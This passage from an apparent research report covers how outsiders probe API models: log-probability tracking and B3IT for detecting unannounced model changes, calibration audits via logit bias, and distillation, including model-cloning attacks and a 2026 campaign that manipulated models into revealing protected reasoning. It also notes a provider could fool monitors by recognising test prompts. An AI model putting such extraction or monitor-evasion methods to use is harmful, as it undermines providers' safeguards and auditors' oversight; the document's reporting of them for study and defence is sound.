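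The estimate is deliberately pessimistic. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, real attackers don't know the rank of a token they haven't yet discovered. The effect of m also depends partly on how they define the measure, because they replace 1/r with the model's ordinary probability for any token outside the top m. A shorter list can therefore lower the estimated risk, even though an attacker who controls k and the temperature could use the same sampling settings without seeing any probabilities.

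The researchers used local models rather than a live API so that they could vary m freely. For Llama 3.1 8B, they estimated that an attacker could extract 20% of the tested book passages with at most 2³² requests per passage. Further training to follow instructions and avoid copying reduced the estimate to 0.4%, and limiting API access as well reduced it to 0.03%.

These percentages describe an unlikely attack, because 2³² requests (about 4.3 billion) would cost around $430,000 even at a hundredth of a cent each, and a provider would probably notice. A low estimated request count also doesn't prove that a passage was in the training data, since the researchers found some passages outside it that were equally easy to produce.

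Shorter lists would also make it harder for outsiders to investigate memorisation. With a model that continues text, an author could submit the start of a passage, request one token and check whether the correct next token is in the top 20. The author could then append the correct token and repeat the test. A list of 5 would miss every correct token ranked from 6 to 20, and without a list the author would have to rely on repeated sampling.

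## Using log-probabilities to detect unannounced model changes

Log-probabilities can also show customers that a provider has changed a model without telling them. A study or safety audit of an API model applies only to the system tested, and a provider can change that system while keeping its name. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and the company reversed it within four days. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that because the name stayed the same throughout, researchers who had evaluated the model days earlier couldn't know whether their findings still applied.

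If a second team fails to reproduce a result, it can't tell whether the first team made a mistake, the two teams used different methods, or the model changed. Similarly, auditors who test a model before its release can't confirm that customers later receive the same model.

Chauvin and colleagues, who made the OpenRouter count, designed a cheap way to detect such changes, called log-probability tracking.

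### How log-probability tracking works

The researcher sends the model the single letter "x", asks for one token of output, and records the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. The researcher repeats this several times, does the same again later, and compares the two sets of responses.

The choice of prompt hardly matters, because fine-tuning a model or storing its weights less precisely usually affects the whole model and so changes its response to almost any prompt. In the team's tests, a 33-token prompt was only about one percentage point better than the prompt "x" at revealing changes.

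The difficulty is that identical requests often return slightly different log-probabilities even when the model hasn't changed. Servers process requests from several customers together, and the size of the group affects how the computer rounds its results. Successive requests may also go to different hardware. For two weeks in August 2025, the log-probabilities in GPT-4.1's response to "x" fluctuated around stable averages. A single unusual reading is therefore weak evidence of a change, and the method compares averages instead:

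S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Here āᵢ is the average log-probability of token i in the first set of responses, b̄ᵢ is its average in the second, and n is the number of distinct tokens in the two sets. If a token is missing from a response's list, the researcher uses the lowest log-probability on that list as an upper bound for the token's log-probability.

A permutation test then shows whether S is larger than noise would explain. The researcher pools the responses, then repeatedly splits them at random into two equal groups and recalculates S. The p-value is the share of splits that give an S at least as large as the original.

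Suppose a researcher follows one token for three days and collects four responses each day.

| Day | Log-probability in each response | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | −1.02, −0.98, −1.01, −0.99 | −1.000 |
| Tuesday | −1.03, −0.97, −1.02, −1.00 | −1.005 |
| Wednesday | −1.07, −1.03, −1.06, −1.04 | −1.050 |

There are 70 ways to divide eight responses into two groups of four. For Monday and Tuesday, 62 of them give a difference of at least 0.005, so the p-value is 62/70, or about 0.89, and the difference looks like noise. For Monday and Wednesday, only the real division and the same division with the groups swapped give a difference as large as 0.05. The p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03, which suggests a real change.

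Hourly checks would need a stricter significance threshold than the usual 0.05, because testing at that level would produce about one false alarm a day even if the model had not changed.

On Wednesday, the token's probability fell from 36.8% to 35.0%. To measure this shift by counting sampled answers, the researcher would need about 5,700 responses from each day just to make the standard error half the size of the shift.

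### Sensitivity and cost

To find out how small a change the method could detect, Chauvin's team built a benchmark called TinyChange. It makes 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it, adding random noise to its weights or removing some of them. They applied it to five open-weight models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters.

They compared log-probability tracking with two methods that use only text. One checks whether the model's accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions has changed. The other, Model Equality Testing, compares the wording of 50-token responses to 25 prompts. The AUC in the table is the probability that a method rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

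| Method | AUC | Annual cost at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume one response to each prompt every hour. The tests behind the AUC scores used ten responses per prompt from each version of the model, so running a full test every hour would cost at least ten times as much with any method. Log-probability tracking would still cost about a thousandth as much as the other methods.

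Log-probability tracking's lead over the algebra questions in overall AUC is small enough to be due to chance. The difference is much clearer for small changes. Log-probability tracking reliably detected the removal of about one weight in 1,000, the smallest share the researchers tried. The algebra questions required the removal of about one in 16, and Model Equality Testing required half. Log-probability tracking could also detect a single step of fine-tuning, in which the model learns from one example.

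All three methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, probably because LoRA changes a model much less than ordinary fine-tuning does. One step of ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights of a small Qwen model about 3,000 times as far as one step of LoRA did.

The method can also miss changes that affect only later tokens. For example, a provider could save money at busy times by making the model end its answers sooner without changing how they begin. Chauvin and colleagues expect such cases to be rare.

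### Suspected changes on live services

The team then monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months, sending each a request every hour. They compared the latest 24 responses with the previous 24 and found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. That is about one change per endpoint every 14 months.

Fireworks AI had the highest rate, at 2.2 changes per endpoint per year. xAI had one suspected change, to Grok 4, and Azure had two, including one to GPT-4o. The team found none at OpenAI, although it monitored 19 of the company's endpoints for almost seven years combined.

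The live monitor could have missed small changes to OpenAI's models, because it was much less sensitive than the laboratory tests. To avoid false alarms, the researchers reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and far outside its recent range. A difference of 1.0 means that token probabilities typically rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. The shift in the three-day example was one-twentieth of that size, so the monitor would not have detected it.

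The researchers also couldn't confirm what caused the 37 shifts. In June and July 2025 they had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, while Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

### Detecting changes from text alone

Most endpoints don't return log-probabilities, so the same group developed a second method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), that needs only text (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*).

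B3IT relies on border inputs, which are prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At a temperature of zero, rounding and server noise can decide which of the two the software chooses, so the answer can vary between identical requests. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, and the model then gives the same answer every time. The noise that complicates log-probability tracking therefore helps B3IT detect changes.

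The researcher finds border inputs by sending thousands of very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one answer. The researcher then collects 50 reference responses to each of five border inputs. Every later check uses three new responses to each of the five inputs, or 15 in total.

Suppose each of the five prompts originally produced two answers equally often. An unchanged model would have a one-in-four chance of giving the same answer three times to any one prompt, and only about a one-in-1,000 chance of doing so for all five. If the model repeated its answer all three times for every prompt, that would be strong evidence of a change.

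On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT had an AUC of 0.9. The best competing text-only method had an AUC of 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at 30 times the cost.

| | Log-probability tracking | B3IT |
|---|---|---|
| What the API must provide | Log-probabilities | A temperature at or near zero, and a visible first token |
| Prompts | "x" works for every model | Five border inputs, which the researcher must find for each model |
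| Annual cost at GPT-4.1 prices | $0.14 for one request an hour, or about $1.40 for ten | $2.20 for 15 requests an hour |
| Overall AUC | 0.915 on five models | 0.9 on nine models |
| Endpoints where it could work | 23% of 710 | 78% of 131 |

The two AUC scores come from different sets of models and changes. When Chauvin and colleagues compared the methods on the same models, B3IT performed almost as well as log-probability tracking. Its AUC was 0.87 for detecting a single step of fine-tuning.

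Losing log-probabilities therefore costs very little money. A complete daily B3IT check would cost about nine cents a year at the same prices. Finding the border inputs takes extra work, but on most of the endpoints the researchers tested, finding one took fewer than 1,500 requests. They would probably have to search again after each substantial change, because border inputs for one model rarely work for another.

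A bigger drawback is that B3IT doesn't work on every model. It failed on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models on Amazon's cloud service because the service hid the reasoning, so the researchers couldn't see the first token. They found no border inputs for a preview of Gemini 3 Flash on either of Google's services. They found some for Claude Sonnet 4.5 through Anthropic's API, but Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface now rejects temperatures below 1 for newer Claude models. GPT-6.2 always reasons before it answers, and OpenAI hides that reasoning. B3IT can therefore replace log-probability tracking on many cheaper models, but probably not on several of the strongest closed ones.

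In a live trial, the researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public record confirmed one of them. On 29 January 2026, Together AI, which hosts open-weight models, began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with twice as many parameters.

### Auditing calibration with logit bias

Researchers can also use logit bias to learn about probabilities that an API hides. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) uses it to check whether a model's probabilities are well calibrated, with one request per question.

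The model answers a yes-or-no question with a single token. The researcher chooses a threshold t between 0 and 1 and adds this bias to the logit for "yes":

b = −ln(t / (1 − t))

With greedy decoding, the model answers "yes" only if its original probability of "yes" was at least t. For a threshold of 0.9, the bias is about −2.2, so a model that originally gave "yes" a probability of 95% will still choose it, but one that gave it 80% will switch to "no". The researcher also adds 50 to the logits of both answers so that the model doesn't choose any other token.

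Each response shows only whether the probability was above or below the threshold. Carlini's team had shown that repeated requests with different biases could determine the exact value. Plaud's team instead uses a different threshold for each group of questions and combines the results.

Suppose a researcher has two random samples of 1,000 questions each and knows the correct answers. In the first sample, the model's probability of "yes" is at least 0.8 for 400 questions, and "yes" is correct for 300 of them. In the second, it is at least 0.9 for 250 questions, and "yes" is correct for 200. Because both samples are random, the researcher can subtract the second result from the first to estimate that about 150 questions per 1,000 have probabilities between 0.8 and 0.9. "Yes" is correct for about 100 of those, or 67%, but the model gave them probabilities of around 85%, so it was overconfident.

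Plaud and colleagues tested the method with four open-weight models on two sets of questions. In six of the eight combinations, it measured calibration error more accurately than sampling one answer or asking the model to state its confidence, the other two methods that use one request per question. With Llama 3.1 8B on a general-knowledge test, its estimate was typically off by 0.012, compared with 0.371 for sampling and 0.404 for stated confidence. Both exceptions involved a Qwen model whose probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, which makes a single sampled answer unusually informative.

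The same responses can be used to correct a poorly calibrated model by choosing a better temperature. This achieved more than 98% of the improvement possible with full access to the probabilities. The method based on repeated requests needed five or six requests per question to do as well.

The team's theoretical estimates suggest that halving the squared error takes about 5.7 times as many questions without access to the probabilities, compared with 2.8 times with them. The calibration test also works only for questions with two possible answers.

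The researchers have not tried the technique on a commercial API. They checked 4,000 biased requests on their own copies of the models, and every answer was on the correct side of the threshold, so they simulated the rest from the known probabilities. A commercial API would have to offer both logit bias and greedy decoding, which rules out Gemini and Anthropic's compatibility interface because neither supports logit bias. The technique would be most useful for a model that accepts logit bias but does not return log-probabilities, as a user reported for OpenAI's gpt-5-chat-latest.

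### Harmless changes, notices and version identifiers

Providers may have good reasons to change a model without renaming it, such as fixing a security problem quickly, replacing hardware or installing faster software. These changes can slightly affect the output without making the model less safe or capable. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) found that 113 prompts at temperature zero were enough to identify the software and type of processor running a model. A sensitive monitor will therefore detect routine maintenance as well as retraining, but can't distinguish between the two.

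One of the 37 suspected changes looks harmless. At a host called Chutes, the tokens in a model's responses changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which probably means the host only changed how it converted tokens to text.

Infrastructure changes can make a model's answers worse. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded some of Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified the problem. At the worst point, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A researcher who receives an alert should therefore repeat part of the original study before deciding whether the results still hold.

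Many of these investigations would be easier if providers announced what they had changed and why. Customers would still need monitoring, because a provider can't announce a fault it hasn't noticed, and customers can miss an announcement. Together AI announced its switch from one Mistral model to another, but programs that requested the old model kept running and received answers from the new one.

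*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that businesses run their own safety and performance tests before adopting an update. This works well when the provider keeps the old version available during the tests. If the provider replaces the model immediately, the business can only find out afterwards.

A version identifier in every response could be more convenient than a notice. OpenAI's API has a field called `system_fingerprint`, meant to identify the system that handled each request. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these identifiers from six model names between March and May 2026, using the same prompt and settings. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different values. Even a dated version of GPT-4o from August 2024, which is meant to stay fixed, returned 129. Chauvin's team had detected no change in that version during the second half of 2025, so the identifier probably changes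 far more often than the model does.

The identifier doesn't predict consistent answers either. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) reports that pairs of OpenAI responses with the same identifier agreed slightly less often than pairs with different ones. In another test, 22 of 100 identical requests produced a different ranking when repeated, though none of the information about the model had changed. Ordinary noise could explain this, but a constant identifier still doesn't guarantee constant results. OpenAI now describes the identifier field as deprecated and has left it out of the Responses API.

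Ristea and Mavroudis describe a stronger identifier, in which secure hardware signs each response with a key tied to particular weights and settings. Any change to the weights or settings would change the identifier, so an auditor could confirm that customers were using the audited model without seeing its weights. The provider would have to install suitable hardware and set the system up honestly. The identifier would also change after harmless maintenance, so auditors would still need to know what the provider had done.

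Outside monitoring doesn't need the provider's help, but a dishonest provider could defeat it by recognising the test prompts and returning stored answers. Researchers could make this harder by varying their prompts. Chauvin and colleagues argue that being caught cheating would damage a provider's reputation more than failing to announce an update.

None of these tools can restore an older model, so *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) advises researchers to record the model version, settings and study date, and to save the raw outputs.

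In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin accepts that providers will make small changes but wants them to disclose every change to a model or its infrastructure. Chauvin also recommends that providers return log-probabilities, especially for open-weight models and for closed models that are not among the most advanced, "where model stealing isn't a threat".

The case is strongest for open-weight models, which accounted for almost all the suspected changes and whose hosts have no secret weights to protect. It is less certain for closed models that are no longer the most advanced, because a smaller competitor might still want to copy one. The recommendation helps least with the most advanced closed models, where safety audits matter most and B3IT is often unavailable too. For those models, auditors will probably have to rely on providers' disclosures or signed records.

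## Distillation and how far withholding probabilities prevents it

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities. AI companies routinely use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. Competitors can also distill a company's models, and log-probabilities are good training data, so the company has a commercial reason to withhold them. But competitors can still train on the text that the API returns to any customer. How much protection withholding log-probabilities gives therefore depends on how much worse a student performs without them.

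### Two ways to train a student

Someone who can see the teacher's probabilities can train the student to match them. At each position in a text, the training program compares the teacher's distribution p with the student's distribution q, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The sum covers every token in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it is large when the student gives a low probability to tokens that the teacher gives a high one. Promptfoo's *Logit Leakage Model Clone*, an entry in a database of security research, includes a typical loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce):

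L = τ² KL(p_τ ‖ q_τ) + λ CE(q, y)

The last term is the cross-entropy, −ln q(y), which is small when the student gives a high probability to y, the token that comes next in the training text. The number λ sets this term's weight. The subscript τ marks probabilities computed at temperature τ. In the earlier example with tokens A, B and C, a temperature of 2 changes the probabilities from 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10 to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.19, so the less likely tokens have more influence on the student. Flatter distributions also produce smaller adjustments, which the factor τ² compensates for.

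A customer who gets only text trains the student to predict the tokens that the teacher wrote:

L = −Σₜ ln q(yₜ)

Developers use the same loss to train models on human writing. The only difference is that the teacher wrote the text.

### What one sampled token leaves out

Suppose the student starts by assigning A, B and C a probability of one third each. Training moves each logit in proportion to the target probability minus the student's current probability. If the student trains on the whole distribution, the targets are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. If it trains on one sampled token, the target is 1 for that token and 0 for the others.

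| What the student sees | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's full distribution | +0.33 | −0.09 | −0.23 |
| The text "A" (66% of the time) | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| The text "B" (24% of the time) | −0.33 | +0.67 | −0.33 |
| The text "C" (10% of the time) | −0.33 | −0.33 | +0.67 |

A student trained on the teacher's distribution learns that B is more than twice as likely as C. Training on only the sampled token "A" pushes B and C down equally, so the student doesn't learn this difference. About a third of the time, the sampled token is B or C, and training on it moves the student away from A, the teacher's most likely answer.

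However, the average of the three text rows, weighted by how often each token occurs, is exactly the first row. In the long run, a student trained on text therefore learns the same thing as one trained on the probabilities, but with sampling noise. The noise can be large at any one position, where it would take about 2,250 samples to estimate A's probability with a standard error of 0.01. But a student trains on millions of positions, and much of the noise cancels out across them.

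The noise also depends on how uncertain the teacher is. The variance of the noise, summed over the vocabulary, is 1 − Σ pᵢ². This is 0.50 in the example, but only 0.04 if the teacher gives one token a probability of 98% and two others 1% each. Many tokens in a computer program or a worked calculation are almost certain given what came before, and for those the probabilities add little information beyond the text.

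Returning probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens wouldn't stop anyone from training a model on them. If those tokens have 97% of the total probability, the student model can learn to match their probabilities and treat the remaining 3% as a single category. The cap mainly hides the differences between very unlikely tokens, so it is a much weaker defence against distillation than against recovery of the output layer, which requires thousands of values per prompt.

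Someone who runs both models can also have the student write the text and the teacher score each token, so that training corrects the student's own mistakes. Doing this through an API requires one that scores text the customer supplies, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't offer for their current closed models.

### A clone of a very small model

*Clone What You Can't Steal* (2025) combines distillation with recovering the teacher's output layer. According to Promptfoo, the attack recovers that layer with fewer than 10,000 random queries, keeps it fixed in the student, and trains the rest of the student on the teacher's probabilities for a public dataset. This took less than 24 hours on a GPU. The student's activations had a cosine similarity of 97.6% with the teacher's, meaning they pointed in nearly the same direction.

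The teacher was distilGPT-2, a smaller version of GPT-2 small with six layers and about 82 million parameters. The students had four or six layers, so the larger one was as deep as the teacher. The largest GPT-3 has 96 layers and more than 2,000 times as many parameters as the teacher. The paper's argument that the attack would also work on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's PaLM-2 is based on calculations of prices and query counts, not on experiments.

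Even for distilGPT-2, the student may be less capable than the teacher despite the high cosine similarity. Using the teacher's own output layer also makes the student's activations more likely to resemble the teacher's. Measuring how much the probabilities helped would require a comparison with a student trained only on the same teacher's text. The first stage requires logits for the whole vocabulary, which have been expensive to collect from OpenAI since it changed its API in March 2024.

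Promptfoo recommends that providers return only the generated tokens. That would block this attack, but a competitor could still train on the text.

### The dispute of mid-2026

Distillation became a public dispute after American companies accused Chinese competitors of using it on their models. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo about DeepSeek on 12 February 2026. Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of what it called the largest known campaign, according to Uren (2026), who writes a cybersecurity newsletter.

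In mid-2026 Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database, called distillation through an API impossible. Stanislav Fort, an AI researcher, made the weaker claim that it was very inefficient without logits. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, and Nathan Lambert, who works on open-weight models, disputed Sanfilippo's claim.

Sanfilippo's claim is right for APIs that return no probabilities, such as Claude's, if distillation means only matching a teacher's probabilities. But it is wrong in the broader sense the companies use, which covers any training on another model's outputs. DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models by training smaller models on reasoning and answers written by its R1 model, without matching any probabilities. This example is not fully conclusive, because DeepSeek had R1's full reasoning and a customer of a closed model usually doesn't have that model's.

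Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. They trained students on data that anyone can easily get from the APIs of existing closed models, then trained them further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The students' reasoning improved as much as it would have with the teacher's full hidden reasoning.

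Fort's claim is correct for a single token, as the three-token example shows. Whether distillation from text is "very" inefficient depends on the comparison. A competitor cares less about the ideal student than about the time and money needed to develop the same ability independently. Anthropic says that distillation takes a fraction of both, though it gives no figures. Some uses of a teacher don't need probabilities. For example, Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria to provide rewards for reinforcement learning.

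So the evidence supports Greenblatt and Lambert on whether distillation through an API is possible, but it is much weaker on how far any particular company has benefited. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of those companies' AI development. The agencies objected to coordinated extraction that got around providers' controls, but called distillation itself a legitimate technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

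The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 only for a later version of V3, if at all. The list also includes both models that returned log-probabilities, such as GPT-4o, and models that never did, such as Claude, so it doesn't show whether log-probabilities affected the distillation.

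Improvement after distillation doesn't prove that the ability came from the teacher. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained a model on outputs from DeepSeek V4 Flash, and it got better at financial reasoning. A model that they trained on its own outputs reached the same score. The study covers one narrow subject and comes from CTGT, a company with a commercial interest in specialised models. Measuring what a student took from a teacher still requires this kind of control.

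Anthropic's safety concern about distillation is that illicit copies of Claude will lack its safeguards. The same experiment gave a result consistent with this concern. The teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was heavily censored on questions sensitive to China, but the student was not. A student can learn a skill from the teacher's text without learning the teacher's restrictions on other subjects.

### How much hidden reasoning is worth

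Companies put more effort into protecting hidden reasoning than probabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, calls written reasoning a prime target in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

On 20 November 2026 OpenAI published an experiment on the value of that reasoning in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. The figures here come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). OpenAI had an "Astra-class" model do programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. It then trained two students that started as the same model, one on the reasoning summaries that customers can see and the other on the exact reasoning. Both then had a small amount of reinforcement learning.

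OpenAI tested them on two cybersecurity tests, SEC-bench Pro and ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browsers. The budget in the table is the approximate number of tokens, weighted by type, that the student could use for reasoning.

| Test | Stage | Budget | Trained on summaries | Trained on exact reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 520,000 | 13.9% | 20.3% |
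| ExploitBench | After | 520,000 | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | After | 16,000 | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before | 520,000 | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 520,000 | 30.6% | 38.4% |

OpenAI concluded that protecting the exact reasoning limits how much ability a student can acquire. The results at the largest budget support this, though less strongly after reinforcement learning. On SEC-bench Pro, the student trained on summaries scored about a ninth as high as the student trained on exact reasoning before reinforcement learning, and four fifths as high afterwards. At the small budget, the student trained on summaries did better, perhaps because it had learned to reason more briefly.

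It is also unclear how much the teacher contributed to either student's score. Measuring this would require the score of the same starting model after reinforcement learning alone.

Javaheri and colleagues are more pessimistic about hiding reasoning. They argue that researchers usually test a defence straight after distillation, but a real competitor would then train the student by reinforcement learning, which can undo the defence. They think an API probably can't prevent distillation if it reveals enough to reconstruct the reasoning approximately.

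They report that reinforcement learning closes all of the gap, but in OpenAI's figures it closes much of the gap and not all of it. The difference could come from the tasks, the amount of reinforcement learning (OpenAI used only a little), or the training data (OpenAI's student learned from plain summaries). Hiding the exact reasoning seems to make distillation less effective, but how much less is still unknown.

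### OpenAI's account of an extraction campaign

Competitors have a motive to extract a model's exact reasoning if it is worth more than summaries. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (30 September 2026) describes an attempt to do so. The operators manipulated interactions with OpenAI's models so that protected reasoning appeared in text they could read. OpenAI said they did not break its encryption or access stored conversations.

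*OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) dates the first activity to 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users, though not all of these attempts necessarily succeeded. There were 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully stopped the campaign.

OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot AI, but it published no technical evidence for this and told Johnson it was withholding details for security reasons. It also said it was unclear whether all the activity was connected. Outside researchers had reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August, and OpenAI says other developers' models have it too.

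OpenAI's November report compares how well two models resist this kind of extraction. Six other models were used as attackers, with only the information a customer would have, and adapted their approach to the replies. The table shows their average success rate.

| What the attacker tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra with newer safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from earlier questions | 54.0% | 0.2% |
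| Reasoning about the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

If each attempt has a 0.2% chance, an attacker needs about 500 attempts per success, compared with about two before. Targeting the current question would now take about 110 attempts. Extraction is still possible, but the extra attempts make it much harder and give OpenAI more chances to notice. The attackers tested were automated, and people with money and months to work might find an approach that none of the six models tried. The comparison changes both the model and the safeguards, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

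The safeguards work on individual requests and on groups of accounts. OpenAI trains the model to refuse to reveal its reasoning, and separate classifiers check inputs and outputs, including the values the model passes to outside tools. The API also ties reasoning to the conversation that produced it. The company looks for links between accounts to find coordinated campaigns, and it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

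Anthropic reported a similar effort on 12 October in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). It said early evidence suggested that its new methods had cut the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99%. According to 日本時事新聞, the company said it mistakenly blocks under 0.1% of legitimate requests and acknowledged that customers still pay for blocked requests. OpenAI's report gives no such error rate.

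Legitimate customers face other problems too. If a developer's program shortens or edits an earlier part of a conversation with GPT-6.2, the API discards the reasoning that followed. The model then has to redo that reasoning, which costs more, takes longer and can make the answer worse. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects to hiding the reasoning at all, because customers pay for those tokens and could use them to notice that an automated agent was going wrong. Hiding the reasoning is a serious drawback for safety, because a summary might leave out the step that would have worried the customer.

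### Defences that change the text

A company could also make its visible text less useful for training. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) alters how the teacher chooses its tokens so that its written reasoning misleads a student trained on it. In an example from a talk of the same title, the teacher still answered 80% of problems correctly, but students trained on its altered text got about 45% right, compared with 62% for students trained on ordinary samples. The altered reasoning was mostly sensible but contained odd fragments, such as computer code in a problem about schoolchildren's money. The speaker expected that a competitor could get around the defence by filtering the text.

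Distillation is hard to prevent because the outputs that make a model useful also make it easier to imitate, as *The Distillation Game* describes. The paper treats distillation as a contest in which the student adapts by giving more weight to the most valuable examples. Adaptive students did much better than passive ones, so a defence that looks strong against a passive student may be weaker against an adaptive one.

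Altered text could be a particular problem for researchers. The US agencies recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. A safety researcher who sends thousands of similar prompts might look suspicious, and would then unknowingly collect false data about the model.

### Whether the companies name log-probabilities

The companies' accounts of distillation concentrate on text and reasoning. Anthropic's February post lists reasoning, coding and tool use among the targets. It doesn't mention log-probabilities, but Anthropic had little reason to include them, since Claude doesn't return them. OpenAI's September statement defines adversarial distillation as the unauthorised use of a model's "outputs or reasoning" to train another. That could include log-probabilities, but the definition doesn't name them. The November safeguards that 日本時事新聞 describes concern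 reasoning, accounts and companies that resell access.

Uren writes that in February Google joined OpenAI and Anthropic in saying that Chinese companies were harvesting its intellectual property. But a reply on Google's forum confirmed that Gemini 3 models no longer returned log-probabilities without giving a reason for the change. The US agencies' three immediate recommendations, which are to detect suspicious use, alter responses and share intelligence, don't include withholding log-probabilities.

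Most of those who have linked the restrictions on log-probabilities to distillation are therefore outsiders. The link is plausible, and a company might not mention it to avoid advertising what would help a competitor. But OpenAI's rules don't suit that purpose well. GPT-5.4 returns log-probabilities only when reasoning is off, which is when they would be most useful to a distiller, because the visible text is then everything the model wrote.

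### What withholding log-probabilities adds

When a company already sells the text and hides the reasoning, withholding log-probabilities probably adds only a little protection against distillation. Claude has never returned them, yet according to Anthropic, competitors still sent it millions of requests to distill it. The probabilities of a visible answer also contain little information about how the model reached it. After a long hidden calculation, the model may be almost certain of the number it is about to write, and a student model that sees the number with its 99% probability learns hardly more than one that sees only the number.

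Withholding probabilities gives more protection to a model that answers without reasoning first, especially on tasks with many reasonable continuations, such as creative writing, where the probabilities would save a distiller a lot of sampling. Apart from their use in the student's loss, probabilities might also expose hidden reasoning. Morris's and Nazir's teams showed that next-token probabilities can reveal a hidden prompt, and a model reads its hidden reasoning before it answers, just as it reads a prompt. If the same methods worked on reasoning, log-probabilities could help a competitor reconstruct it. However, those methods needed far more than 20 values per position, and both teams tested them on prompts, not on reasoning.

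Withholding probabilities does only a little to prevent distillation, and it deprives researchers of an exact measurement that needs few queries. Many of them have to sample repeatedly instead, which can look like a distillation attack. Anthropic describes large volumes of highly repetitive prompts on a narrow subject as a hallmark of distillation, and a study that estimates the probability of a rare failure produces much the same pattern.

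Limiting how many log-probabilities each account can request wouldn't separate researchers from distillers. The campaigns that Anthropic described in February averaged about 700 exchanges per account, fewer than the 900 responses in the earlier example of estimating a single probability by sampling. A company would have to check who each customer is. It could then give verified researchers log-probabilities for tens of thousands of prompts, which is enough for most studies and a tiny fraction of what the alleged distillers collected.

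## Remote access to the activations of open-weight models

Log-probabilities describe only the last step of a model's computation. Researchers who need activations must use open-weight models, but the largest of these are too big for most university departments to run. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) gives the example of a 530-billion-parameter model, which fills a terabyte of GPU memory spread over several machines.

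The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a US research service that runs large open-weight models on its own computers and lets researchers read and change the models' activations remotely.

Northeastern University developed NDIF, and a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois provides the processors. As of December 2026, the service is free for education and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. Its hosted models include Llama 3.1 models of various sizes and DeepSeek-R1 models, according to NDIF's *Get Started*. NDIF's home page, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, also shows gpt-oss-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, and offers to load other models on demand. NDIF recruited testers for on-demand loading in September 2025 (NDIF, 2025).

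### How NDIF runs an experiment

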